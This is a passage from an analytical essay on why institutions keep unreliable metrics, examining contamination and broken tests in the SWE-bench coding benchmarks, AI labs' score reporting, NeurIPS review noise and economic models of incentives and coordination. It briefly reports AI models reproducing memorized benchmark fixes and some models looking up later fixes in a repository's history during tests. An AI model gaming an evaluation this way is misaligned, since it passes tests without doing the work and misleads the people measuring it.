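OpenAI also tested for contamination by having its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Google's model once did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that some answers were in the training data of all three models, but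 much weaker evidence of how many, because OpenAI published examples and no count.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination first among the reasons for building it. OpenAI had also questioned models about Pro and found only rarer and milder cases of contamination, but it did not report a similar review of Pro's tests. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, someone outside OpenAI published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro problems and pleaded with readers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature, and one set would fail any model that did not reproduce a bug.

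OpenAI published its own audit of Pro on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then examined those in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, panels of five engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on about 30 percent and retracted its recommendation four and a half months after making it, without naming a replacement.

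The true share could be higher, because the 445 problems that passed the filter got no further review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and problems whose tests are lenient produce few failures. That may be why the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark, although the outside audit in February had found them often.

### A score above the ceiling

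The engineers reviewed only 138 of the 500 problems in Verified, all of which o3 had found difficult, so their figure of 59.4 percent, or 82 problems, does not extend to the other 362. If no model can fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score is (500 − 82) / 500, or 83.6 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark, which would put the highest fair score at 41 percent, about half of what the best models were already scoring.

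In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 95.0 percent on Verified, according to a table that R&D World compiled from the companies' documents. The score means that Fable 5 passed an average of 475 problems per trial over five trials. Even if it solved all 418 sound problems each time, it must also have passed an average of 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible.

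Fable 5's score of 80.0 percent on Pro was also too high. The engineers counted about 180 problems in Pro whose tests wrongly reject good work, and the agents counted about 170. These counts leave out problems with lenient tests, which raise scores. Good work could therefore score at most 75 to 77 percent.

Contamination could explain these scores, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives GPT-5.2's score as 80 percent, or 400 problems. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, GPT-5.2 solved 369 of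 the 418 sound ones, or 88 percent, and its official score would have been too low even with the extra 31.

A strong model might also guess the hidden requirements. OpenAI concedes that some models might create "get_annotation" unprompted. The surrounding code often shows how a project's programmers name things, and a better model would pick up more of these clues. But Fable 5 would have had to guess right on about 70 percent of the faulty problems, which seems like a lot when the descriptions never mention the required names and features.

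Or OpenAI may have counted too many faults. One engineer's objection was enough to send a problem to a second team for confirmation. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the problems have errors, which would limit fair scores to a maximum of 90 to 95 percent. Fable 5 could then have reached its score fairly, but only if the low end of that estimate is right and it solved every sound problem.

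A model can also look up the answer while it works if the copy of the project it receives includes later changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models did this on Pro. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting the later history and cutting off internet access.

Ganhotra reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it disclosed that its own contamination checks had flagged some of the problems in both Verified and Pro. So Anthropic and OpenAI agree that models have memorized some answers. They could still disagree about how much this raises scores, since a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway. Comparing a model's scores on the sound and the faulty problems would help test this, but outsiders can't do that for either benchmark because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual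 problems. Contamination probably accounts for part of Fable 5's excess, but nobody has published the figures needed to say how much.

### Mostly bias

By the definitions used here, most of these faults are biases. A faulty test lowers the score by rejecting the same correct fix every time, and a memorized answer raises it every time, so running the benchmark more often reduces neither error. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. This is a third bias, and like memorization it makes models look better.

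Some faults do add noise. If a description has two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, a model may pick the accepted one on one attempt and the other on the next. If a model had a 50 percent chance on each of the 82 faulty problems, its total would typically vary by only √(82 × 0.25), or about 4.5, problems. That is 0.9 percentage points, while the bias could be as large as 16 points. Epoch AI has also found 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers, and leaves them out.

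Like differences in prompts and computers, the distinction matters less to a customer comparing two companies, because each company's models have memorized a different, unknown share of the answers.

### Who kept reporting the scores

The table lists which of the two benchmarks appeared in some of the main releases after OpenAI's first notice.

| Release | Date in 2026 | OpenAI had advised against | Scores reported |
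|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | Verified | Verified 93.9%, Pro 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April | Verified | Both, with a note on memorization |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23 | Verified | Pro 58.6%, with a note on memorization |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9 | Verified | Verified 95.0%, Pro 80.0% |
| SWE-1.7 (Cognition) | July 8 | Both, from that day | Neither |
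| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 9 | Both | Pro 64.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | Both | Neither |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | November 24 | Both | Neither |

Other companies also used Pro. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists scores for new models from MiniMax in March and Meta in April, and Hyrax (2026) mentions that the Chinese company Z.AI claimed first place on Pro with its GLM-5.1.

Anthropic's use of Verified after February meets the definition of retention, because its note on memorization shows that it knew of the contamination and it kept advertising the scores. OpenAI did much the same with Pro. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) marks the Pro score with an asterisk and notes that labs have seen evidence of memorization. OpenAI also reported a Pro score for GPT-5.6 Sol the day after its retraction, though the launch material may already have been finished.

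By the autumn, some launches had dropped both benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) report several coding benchmarks, but neither Verified nor Pro. In July, Cognition, which makes coding agents, had already left both out of the table in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which used a related test called SWE-Bench Multilingual.

Many companies moved to a newer benchmark called DeepSWE. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with it in its ranking of coding agents in mid-June. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September, and *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that all four companies quoted DeepSWE scores at launch.

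This fits the coordination explanation fairly well. If only one company drops a popular benchmark, its model becomes harder to compare, and customers may suspect a bad score. After an independent tester adopted a replacement, four rivals were using it within three months. But scores on Verified were also close to the maximum by then. A company whose last model scored 95 percent has little further improvement to advertise, and might have dropped the benchmark even if every problem in it had been sound.

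The sunk-cost explanation fits OpenAI badly. OpenAI had paid for thousands of expert reviews to build Verified, but disowned it 18 months later. It then publicly recommended Pro and withdrew that recommendation too. Anthropic had invested less in Verified and kept using it longer. Anthropic also had the best scores, so its behavior fits the identity explanation, but it would also fit an ordinary wish to advertise a good result.

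Switching benchmarks also takes work. To put Pro on its public dashboard, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety fixed several faults in the testing software and checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI took an easier course with Verified, which it still runs but now labels "Flawed", so readers at least see a warning next to the score.

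It is unclear how much better the new scores are. The launch figures on DeepSWE were 67.4 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie points out that companies tested their own models in their own setups and often copied their rivals' scores from elsewhere. On AutomationBench, another benchmark in these launches, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and Meta reported 50.3 for the same model. If differences in setup shifted DeepSWE scores by that much, they would outweigh the 8-point spread between the models.

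Companies also advertise scores on benchmarks that only they can run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, but outsiders cannot check the problems for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

### Did OpenAI withdraw a test it was losing?

The timing of the July retraction made some people suspicious. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-5.6* that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on Pro, 80 percent to 64.6 percent, and suggested that this might help explain why OpenAI criticized the benchmark the day before releasing Sol.

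The earlier scores give the suspicion some support. OpenAI's models had been doing well on Pro when it recommended the benchmark in February. GPT-5.2 had set a record of 55.6 percent in December, and devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified* describes a later ranking in which GPT-5.4 led with 59.1 percent to 51.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI endorsed Pro while it was ahead and retracted the endorsement when it was 15 points behind. It also gained when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, which raised the overall score of OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76. The agent had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in that firm's ranking.

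Rivalry may well have influenced when OpenAI published its audit, but that is a poor reason to doubt the faults it reported. OpenAI reported Pro in April even though its own table had Claude Opus 4.7 ahead by 64.3 percent to 58.6. A company that only cared about looking good could have left that row out. Outsiders had also reached similar conclusions about Pro before OpenAI did. The February audit had found many faulty tests, and Artificial Analysis removed Pro because models could copy the answers.

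Fable 5 solved about 585 of Pro's 731 problems and Sol about 472. By the engineers' count, 482 of the problems are sound. At one extreme, Fable 5's lead could have come entirely from broken problems, which it passed through memory or good guesses, and the two models could be almost equally good on the sound ones. At the other, both could have passed the same number of broken problems, which would make Fable 5 far better on the sound ones. OpenAI's September figures for other benchmarks are mixed. Sol scored 72.7 percent on DeepSWE to Fable 5's 69.9, but 37.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to Fable 5's 44.5. The 15-point lead on Pro probably overstated Fable 5's advantage, but these results don't show that Sol was the better programmer.

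### Researchers who distrust leaderboards and use them

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied academic researchers, who, unlike companies, mostly don't have products to sell. They interviewed eight computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they choose AI models and what they think of leaderboards. Three worked on natural language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another field.

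All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior", meaning a starting guess that narrows the search. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and one mentioned that Meta tested many variants before releasing Llama 4. Ignorance of the problem therefore cannot explain why this group consulted leaderboards.

For most of the eight participants, "use despite distrust" seems to describe fairly light use of leaderboards. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and others they trusted. The study's count of who raised each theme also lists skepticism for six participants, not eight.

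All three language researchers said that reviewers expect their papers to include a comparison with the top models. One described it as "a tradition". Reviewers had also questioned the use of smaller models, which one participant thought unfair to academics who cannot afford to run the largest ones. The researchers in the other fields reported no such pressure.

This is a small-scale example of the coordination explanation. A language researcher who thinks the rankings are mostly luck still has to include the comparison, because a paper without it may be rejected. The demand is partly reasonable, however, since a new method that beats only weak models may not be worth publishing. A reviewer can ask for strong comparisons without caring which model ranks first or second.

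Eight interviews can show that such motives exist, but they provide almost no evidence of how common they are. The participants were all students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, and some already knew the interviewer. He conducted and coded every interview himself, and he works on language models and uses leaderboards. Sadeghi and colleagues also relied entirely on participants' own accounts of what they did. The fields differed quite sharply, but with only one to three participants in each, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

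### When two committees judge the same papers

The reviewers whom language researchers try to satisfy also introduce noise. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured this noise twice. Acceptance there can determine who gets a job or a promotion, so a committee's decision serves as an incentive metric.

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. The results for 166 papers were as follows.

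| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The estimated reliability of one committee's verdict, based on the correlation between their decisions, is about 0.33. That is several times the figure for a fund's three-year return, but far below the usual standard of 0.90.

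The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 percent, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the review process. Decisions were about as arbitrary as in 2014, although many people had expected them to become more so because submissions had grown more than fivefold.

The conference changed little in response. In 2016 it tried larger panels of reviewers and separate ratings for qualities such as novelty and clarity, though it is unclear whether the 2014 result prompted this. It still decides on nearly every paper through a single committee and accepts about a quarter of submissions. The organizers of the 2021 experiment concluded that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the choice even more arbitrary.

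NeurIPS is a clearer example than SWE-bench of keeping a metric after evidence against it. The fault is noise, because a second committee often reverses the first one's decision. The organizers knew about the evidence because they produced it. They also published it, which is hard to reconcile with the identity explanation, at least in their case.

The simplest reason for keeping the system is that a better one would take much more reviewing. Having two committees judge every paper and combining their verdicts would raise the reliability from 0.33 to about 0.50, according to the formula from the first section. Four committees would raise it to about 0.66. With more than 9,000 submissions in 2021, even two committees would have required thousands of extra reviewers or twice the work from each. The existing system also does part of its job well, since both committees rejected 101 of the 166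 papers in 2014.

That argument applies to the conference, which has to choose papers somehow. It is weaker for the universities and companies that count NeurIPS papers when they hire, because any one of them could start reading candidates' rejected papers as well as the accepted ones without waiting for other employers. Students have less freedom, because a student who stopped submitting to NeurIPS over its noisy decisions would still be competing for jobs against people with NeurIPS papers.

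## Theory: when keeping a noisy metric is a reasonable choice

NeurIPS had a practical reason for keeping a selection process it knew was unreliable, since a better one would have needed far more reviewers. Economists argue more generally that incentives are meant to change what people do next, and that a score can do this even if it depends mostly on luck. That argument is sound under certain conditions, which some of the institutions described so far do not meet.

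### Paying for a noisy score

In the standard model of incentive pay, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works, only a score that adds luck to effort. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a share of the score. A bigger share makes the employee work harder, but it also makes the employee's income less predictable, so anyone who dislikes risk will want a higher salary in return. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derive the share that best balances these effects. If each extra unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, it is

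share = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is the employee's aversion to risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and σ² is the noise variance of the score. With r × c = 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 cuts the best share from 0.5 to 0.1. It never reaches zero, however noisy the score. An employer who learns that a score is mostly luck should therefore pay less for it but not stop paying for it.

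An employer who learns this and changes nothing does badly in the same model. In the table, r and c are 1, and the gain from the bonus is the value of the extra effort minus the cost of the effort and risk to the employee.

| Noise variance | Share of the score paid out | Gain compared with a flat salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (the best share) | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 (the best share) | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
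| 9 | 0.5 (unchanged) | −0.75 |

A bonus set at twice the best share is no better than a flat salary, and a larger one is worse. So the model can be used to justify small bonuses for noisy scores. It is harder to justify the bonuses at the mutual funds that set the maximum at more than twice the salary, if their managers' pay really varies that much.

Sometimes even a small bonus is a mistake. The formula assumes the first bit of extra effort costs the employee almost nothing. If it costs 0.2 per unit, a share below 0.2 adds risk to the employee's income without producing any extra effort. In the example, the best bonus would still produce a gain of 0.07 with a noise variance of 1, but with a variance of 9 every bonus would do harm.

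Averaging a score over several years makes it much more reliable but doesn't improve incentives in this model. One year's effort changes an eight-year average by only an eighth as much as it changes that year's score, so the firm has to pay eight times as much per point to get the same effort. The employee then bears the same total risk as with yearly bonuses. The longer record still helps the firm find out who is skilled. Adding patients or test questions within the year can both help identify skill and encourage effort, because the same effort affects all of them.

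### Contests that luck decides

Many institutions reward rank instead of the score itself. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, model a contest between two equally able workers, in which whoever produces more gets the larger of two fixed prizes, no matter how small the margin. Each worker keeps adding effort until

marginal cost of effort = prize gap × g(0)

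where g(0) measures how often the contest is so close that slightly more output would change the winner. If luck is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0) and so halves the incentive. Doubling the gap between the prizes restores it.

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 on average, and luck has a standard deviation of $20,000. A prize gap of about $71,000 brings out the most efficient effort, so the winner should get about $135,500 and the loser $64,500. If the standard deviation doubles, the prizes should be about $171,000 and $29,000. The average prize is still $100,000, so the extra noise costs the employer nothing, provided the workers don't mind the risk.

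Both workers make the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins. An efficient contest between equals would therefore produce a correlation near zero, like Kahneman's. Lazear and Rosen conclude that such contests need a good deal of luck. With too little luck, each worker could win by working slightly harder than the other, and there may be no level of effort at which both would settle.

Ranking also removes luck that affects everyone equally. A falling stock market lowers every adviser's returns but leaves their order unchanged. However, a comparison between two people depends on the individual luck of both. Lazear and Rosen calculate that ranking therefore reduces noise only if shared luck varies more than individual luck.

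### Where the defense fails

In both models, the score is used only to set pay. In practice, pension funds hire managers with high past returns, and patients may choose surgeons by their published death rates. A score used to choose people has to measure skill, so low reliability is a serious fault in such a score, even if it also motivates people. A firm could reasonably keep a small yearly bonus based on a noisy score but stop using the score for promotions.

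The defense is also weaker for people who dislike risk. Lazear and Rosen calculated how much effort workers with different amounts of other income would exert under the best possible contest. On their scale, the most efficient effort is 1 and a worker's pay averages a little under 1.

| Noise variance | Effort of a worker with other income of 100 | Effort of a worker with other income of 25 |
|---|---|---|
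| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.942 |
| 12 | 0.842 | 0.574 |

Bigger prizes no longer make up for the noise, because losing would leave the poorer worker too badly off. At the highest noise level, the same worker would make an effort of 0.81 if the employer paid a share of output instead of prizes. An institution with a very noisy metric may therefore do better to base pay on the score itself instead of on a ranking.

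There is also no reason to pay for a score that effort cannot change. A bonus for a rise in the oil price exposes an oil company's chief executive to risk without getting any extra work. Fund managers are a less obvious case because they can work harder, but the studies of their bonuses leave it unclear how much this improves their returns.

Effort can also raise a score at the expense of something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' scores on basic skills tests. Suppose teaching creative thinking, which the tests do not cover, is just as valuable, and each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from it. The best share is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even if the test is perfectly reliable. If each extra hour of test preparation takes a full hour from teaching creative thinking, the best share is zero.

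They also prove a stronger result for builders who remodel homes. If careful work is essential but nobody can measure it, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do a fair amount of good work for a fixed wage. They offer it as one reason why incentive pay is rarer than one would expect from simpler models. No reliability study could detect this problem, because it comes from what the score leaves out.

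### Scores that stop separating people

A metric may also be informative when an institution adopts it and become noisy later. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, who study organizations, argued in 1994 that this happens to most performance measures. In *The running down of performance measures* (2010), Meyer attributes it to how people respond to being measured. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, calls the resulting weak link between indicators and performance the "performance paradox."

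Meyer and Gupta gave four reasons why scores on a measure converge. People may get better at their work until they all score about the same, or they may learn to raise their scores without getting better. The institution may replace its weakest performers, which leaves a more uniform group, or it may suppress the differences that remain. If scores converge while the amount of luck in them stays the same, they become less reliable, as happens among the top few models on an AI leaderboard.

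A low reliability figure can be a sign of success. If a score has led every clinician to screen patients properly, the remaining differences between clinicians may be mostly luck, and abolishing the score could let standards slip. But reliability could be just as low if clinicians have merely learned to choose easy measures, in which case abolishing the score would lose nothing. An institution needs other evidence of performance to tell these cases apart. Even if the score is keeping standards up, the institution would do better to use it as a minimum standard than to rank clinicians by it.

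### Ten labs and a better metric

The coordination explanation applies whether or not the old metric is worth having. Suppose ten AI labs each advertise their scores on one benchmark. Customers want to compare models, so a benchmark is more useful for advertising when more labs use it. The old benchmark's value to a lab equals the share of labs that use it, and a better benchmark's value is 1.5 times the share that use that one. The table shows what a lab gets from each choice.

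| Other labs that have switched | If this lab stays | If this lab switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.50 |

All ten labs would be better off if they all switched, but switching benefits a lab only after four others have done it. In a large group, the share that must already have switched is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. It falls to 25 percent if the new benchmark is three times as good as the old one. In a group of ten, however, a lab would gain by switching alone only if the new benchmark were more than ten times as good.

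Four labs switching together could start the change, since a fifth would then gain by joining them. Until others joined, though, each of the four would get 0.6 instead of 1. A group of seven would gain immediately, with each lab getting 1.05. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, describe the same difficulty with technical standards. When users can only switch gradually, the early ones bear most of the temporary losses from being incompatible with everyone else, and a better standard may never catch on.

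Farrell and Saloner also point out the opposite danger, that a change can happen too easily. Newcomers have no reason to care about the loss to existing users, who are "stranded" if a new standard wins. Researchers who built their reputations on an old benchmark could lose in this way even if the new benchmark is better overall.

In an earlier model (1985), Farrell and Saloner showed that firms don't get stuck with an old standard if they move one after another and each knows that the others want to switch, because the first can count on the rest to follow. They may get stuck if each is unsure what the others want. A public audit could therefore help labs coordinate even if they all already distrusted the benchmark, because each would learn that the others had seen the same evidence. It would help much more if the labs also said how they meant to respond.

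*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares negotiating before anyone commits, as standards committees do, with waiting for one firm to move irrevocably and hoping others follow. In the ten-lab game, a lab that leads gets a payoff of only 0.15 for a while, but labs that agree to switch on the same day always get at least 1. A tester with no model of its own to sell, such as Artificial Analysis in the move to DeepSWE, would probably lose less by leading such a change than a lab would.

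### Being wrong alone

A manager might also keep a bad metric because dropping it would make them look incompetent. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. According to the summary in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), able people see parts of the same truth while others see unrelated noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able.

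The same reasoning applies to metrics. Suppose two executives decide in turn whether to keep one. Each has a 50 percent chance of being able, and neither knows whether he is. Able executives all get the same evidence about the metric, which is right 80 percent of the time. The others each get evidence that is right only half the time. The first executive keeps the metric, which suggests that his evidence favored it, but the second has evidence against it. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second executive thinks the metric is equally likely to be good or bad. The table shows how likely outsiders will think he is to be able once they learn whether the metric was good, if they assume he followed his own evidence.

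| Second executive's choice | Metric proves good | Metric proves bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Drops it | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If the second executive wrongly keeps the metric along with the first, outsiders still see a 46 percent chance that he is able. If he wrongly drops it alone, their estimate falls to 13 percent. Even if he is right to drop it, the estimate is only 53 percent, because able people tend to agree and a disagreement suggests that one of the two is not able. He therefore keeps the metric. Outsiders who realize that he would have copied the first executive anyway learn nothing from his choice and leave their estimate at 50 percent, which is still better for him than the 33 percent he would average by dropping the metric.

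Scharfstein and Stein thought that this copying required able people to make the same mistakes. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) proved that it usually doesn't. Suppose able executives get their evidence independently, and 60 percent of metrics of this kind are good. If the first executive keeps the metric and the second then sees evidence against it, the chance that it is good returns to 60 percent. The second executive keeps it too, because he will look best if his choice proves right, and the metric is more likely to be good than bad.

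He will keep the metric even if he expects it to do harm. If a good metric brings a benefit of 1 and a bad one does damage of 2, the expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. His institution would be better off without the metric, but his reputation depends on how often he is right, not on how much harm his mistakes do. Jones and Martinez found that pension funds sent money to managers with good records, whatever the funds expected of them, which fits this kind of model.

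Models differ on who should be most willing to break away. Unlike earlier research, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with a high reputation copy less, because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome hurts them less. If this model is right, reformers should approach the most respected institutions first.

Sociologists have a related explanation that doesn't assume anyone calculates personal risks. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, and then avoid checking too closely whether they work. A hospital without quality scores, for example, may not look well run. On this account, an institution may keep publishing a metric while quietly paying people on some other basis, which would not count as keeping it as an incentive.

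### Admitting a past mistake

Sticking with a failing project can be a rational way to protect one's reputation, though it is usually seen as a sunk-cost error. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who pay to keep projects going and must decide when to give up. More able managers have better projects and hold out longer, so outsiders take giving up as a sign of low ability. Less able managers then hold out to avoid that judgment, and more able ones hold out even longer to set themselves apart.

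This changes when an outside event forces some managers to stop regardless of their ability. Others with poor projects can stop then too, and outsiders cannot tell who had no choice. Under assumptions that Grenadier and colleagues consider reasonable, an event that forces 1 percent of projects to close leads managers to close 10 percent. They cite Raghuram Rajan's work on New England banks, which seem to have underreported their bad loans for much of 1988 and 1989 and then written many of them off together when bad news came.

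A similar calculation works for metrics. Suppose half of all executives are good at choosing metrics, and private audits find that the chosen metric is mostly noise at 20 percent of the good executives' firms and 60 percent of the others'. If only firms with bad audits drop their metrics, outsiders will put the chance that an executive who drops one is good at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. Now suppose a new rule makes half of all firms change metrics regardless of their audits, and the remaining firms with bad audits change theirs too. The chance rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43 percent, so dropping a metric does much less damage to an executive's reputation.

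A common switch date can therefore help people who are hiding a mistake as well as people who are waiting for each other. It hides a mistake only if outsiders believe that some firms with sound metrics had to switch too. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, managers who expect such an event wait for it, so announcing a date two years ahead might also keep some bad metrics in use until then.

A public audit should remove this motive. Once outsiders know that a metric is mostly noise, dropping it reveals nothing more about the person who chose it. Fear of exposure could therefore explain why executives kept quiet after a private dinner with Kahneman, but it doesn't explain well why Congress kept MIPS after MedPAC had publicly criticized it. People who need to justify past spending to themselves, however, might defend the metric even more strongly after a public attack.

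### A skilled person's metric

In work published from 2000 onward, George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity to the usual economic model of choice, so that people care about living up to their idea of who they are as well as about money. Suppose a new bonus scheme would raise an investment adviser's expected pay by $5,000 a year but end his standing as a top-ranked stock picker, which he values at $20,000 a year. He will oppose the scheme unless someone offers him at least another $15,000 a year. A promise to let him keep his past bonuses would not be enough, because he would still lose his future standing.

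In this example the adviser may accept that the rankings are mostly luck and still want to keep them. The model can explain why he would reject the evidence only if we also assume that people have some choice about what they believe. He would then lose his $20,000 of self-regard by believing Kahneman's correlations, but very little by disbelieving them, because one adviser's opinion hardly affects what the firm does. Executives who set the bonuses have more to lose from a false belief, so the identity explanation should be weaker for them unless they rose through the same rankings.

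Akerlof and Kranton also argued that employees who identify with their organization will work hard for less incentive pay. That weakens the case for a noisy bonus at firms with committed staff, since those employees would work nearly as hard without it.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below applies these models to four events. "Protecting existing rewards" means nobody loses a bonus, job or title already won under the old metric. If this alone ends the resistance, people were probably defending their income, a motive that none of the five explanations requires. New managers are a fair test of the sunk-cost explanation only if they were not promoted on the old metric. Having everyone switch on the same date is less useful for telling the explanations apart, because several of them predict it will work.

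| Explanation | An audit becomes public | New managers arrive | A common switch date is set | Existing rewards are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | High scorers dispute it | Resistance falls if the newcomers did not rise by the metric | High scorers still object | Little effect unless high scorers also keep their standing |
| Sunk cost | Fear of exposure ends, but those justifying their spending to themselves dig in | They drop the metric | Many switch on the date, and some delay until then | Helps if it avoids an admission that past rewards were undeserved |
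| Coordination | Helps if users learn that others also want to switch | Little effect | Nearly everyone switches | Helps users whom the change would strand |
| Defensibility | The metric gives less cover, so they look for another respectable one | Little effect, since newcomers need cover too | They switch if the new metric protects them as well | Little effect |
| Metric still worth having | They reduce its weight but keep it | Little effect | They switch only if the new metric is better for its cost | Little effect |

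## Experiments on luck, sunk cost, identity and coordination

The records of pension funds, Medicare and AI companies usually fit several explanations, because nobody varied one cause while holding the others constant. Experimenters can change who made a decision, what it cost or what people know about each other's wishes, and then see who sticks with a losing choice. Most participants were students or online workers playing for small sums, so a bonus committee might behave differently.

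### Judging people by their luck

People might feel that a lucky performer deserves more than an unlucky one even when they have no pride, past spending or rivals to worry about. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies that tested this with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions and gambles for money that others had made under uncertainty, and how each had turned out. They rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The students knew everything the decision maker had known, so the outcome was no help in judging the decision, but they still rated the thinking as better when things had turned out well.

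The first of these studies had only 20 participants, and each rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, using separate groups for good and bad outcomes, and found the same bias.

Luck affects how much people pay others, as well as how they rate them in questionnaires, where no money is at stake. University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?* summarizes an experiment by Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013). A participant called the agent chose either a lottery or a safe payment for another participant, the principal. The principal then divided some money between the agent and an uninvolved third person. Principals blamed agents for the lottery's result whichever option the agents had chosen. For instance, an agent who had chosen the safe payment got less if the lottery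 would have paid well.

The summary suggests that people bring this habit of judging by results from ordinary life. A venture that pays off was often more promising than it looked, so an agent who passed it up may not have investigated it carefully. At a firm whose yearly results have a reliability of 0.10, a good year is real but slight evidence of skill, and people err by giving it too much weight.

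In *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), principals could see exactly how much effort an agent had made, but luck still swayed their judgments. Such judgments weaken the incentive to work hard. Suppose hard work raises an agent's chance of a good result from 40 to 60 percent, and the principal can impose a $5 fine. Hard work saves the agent $5 if the principal fines laziness, but only 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average if the principal fines bad results.

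Brownback and Kuhn tested two remedies for this bias, and neither worked. Principals who could choose whether to learn about luck did not avoid the information that biased them, and handing the judgment to independent third parties did not help. When agents controlled the information, they used that control to limit their own punishment.

This bias probably affects organizations too, since some boards gave their chief executives raises after a tax windfall. It would also explain how Kahneman's executives could accept his correlations over dinner and still feel, at the end of the year, that the adviser with the best return had earned the biggest bonus. It explains less well why institutions reject a better metric, because a more reliable score would also produce winners to reward.

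### Money spent and decisions made

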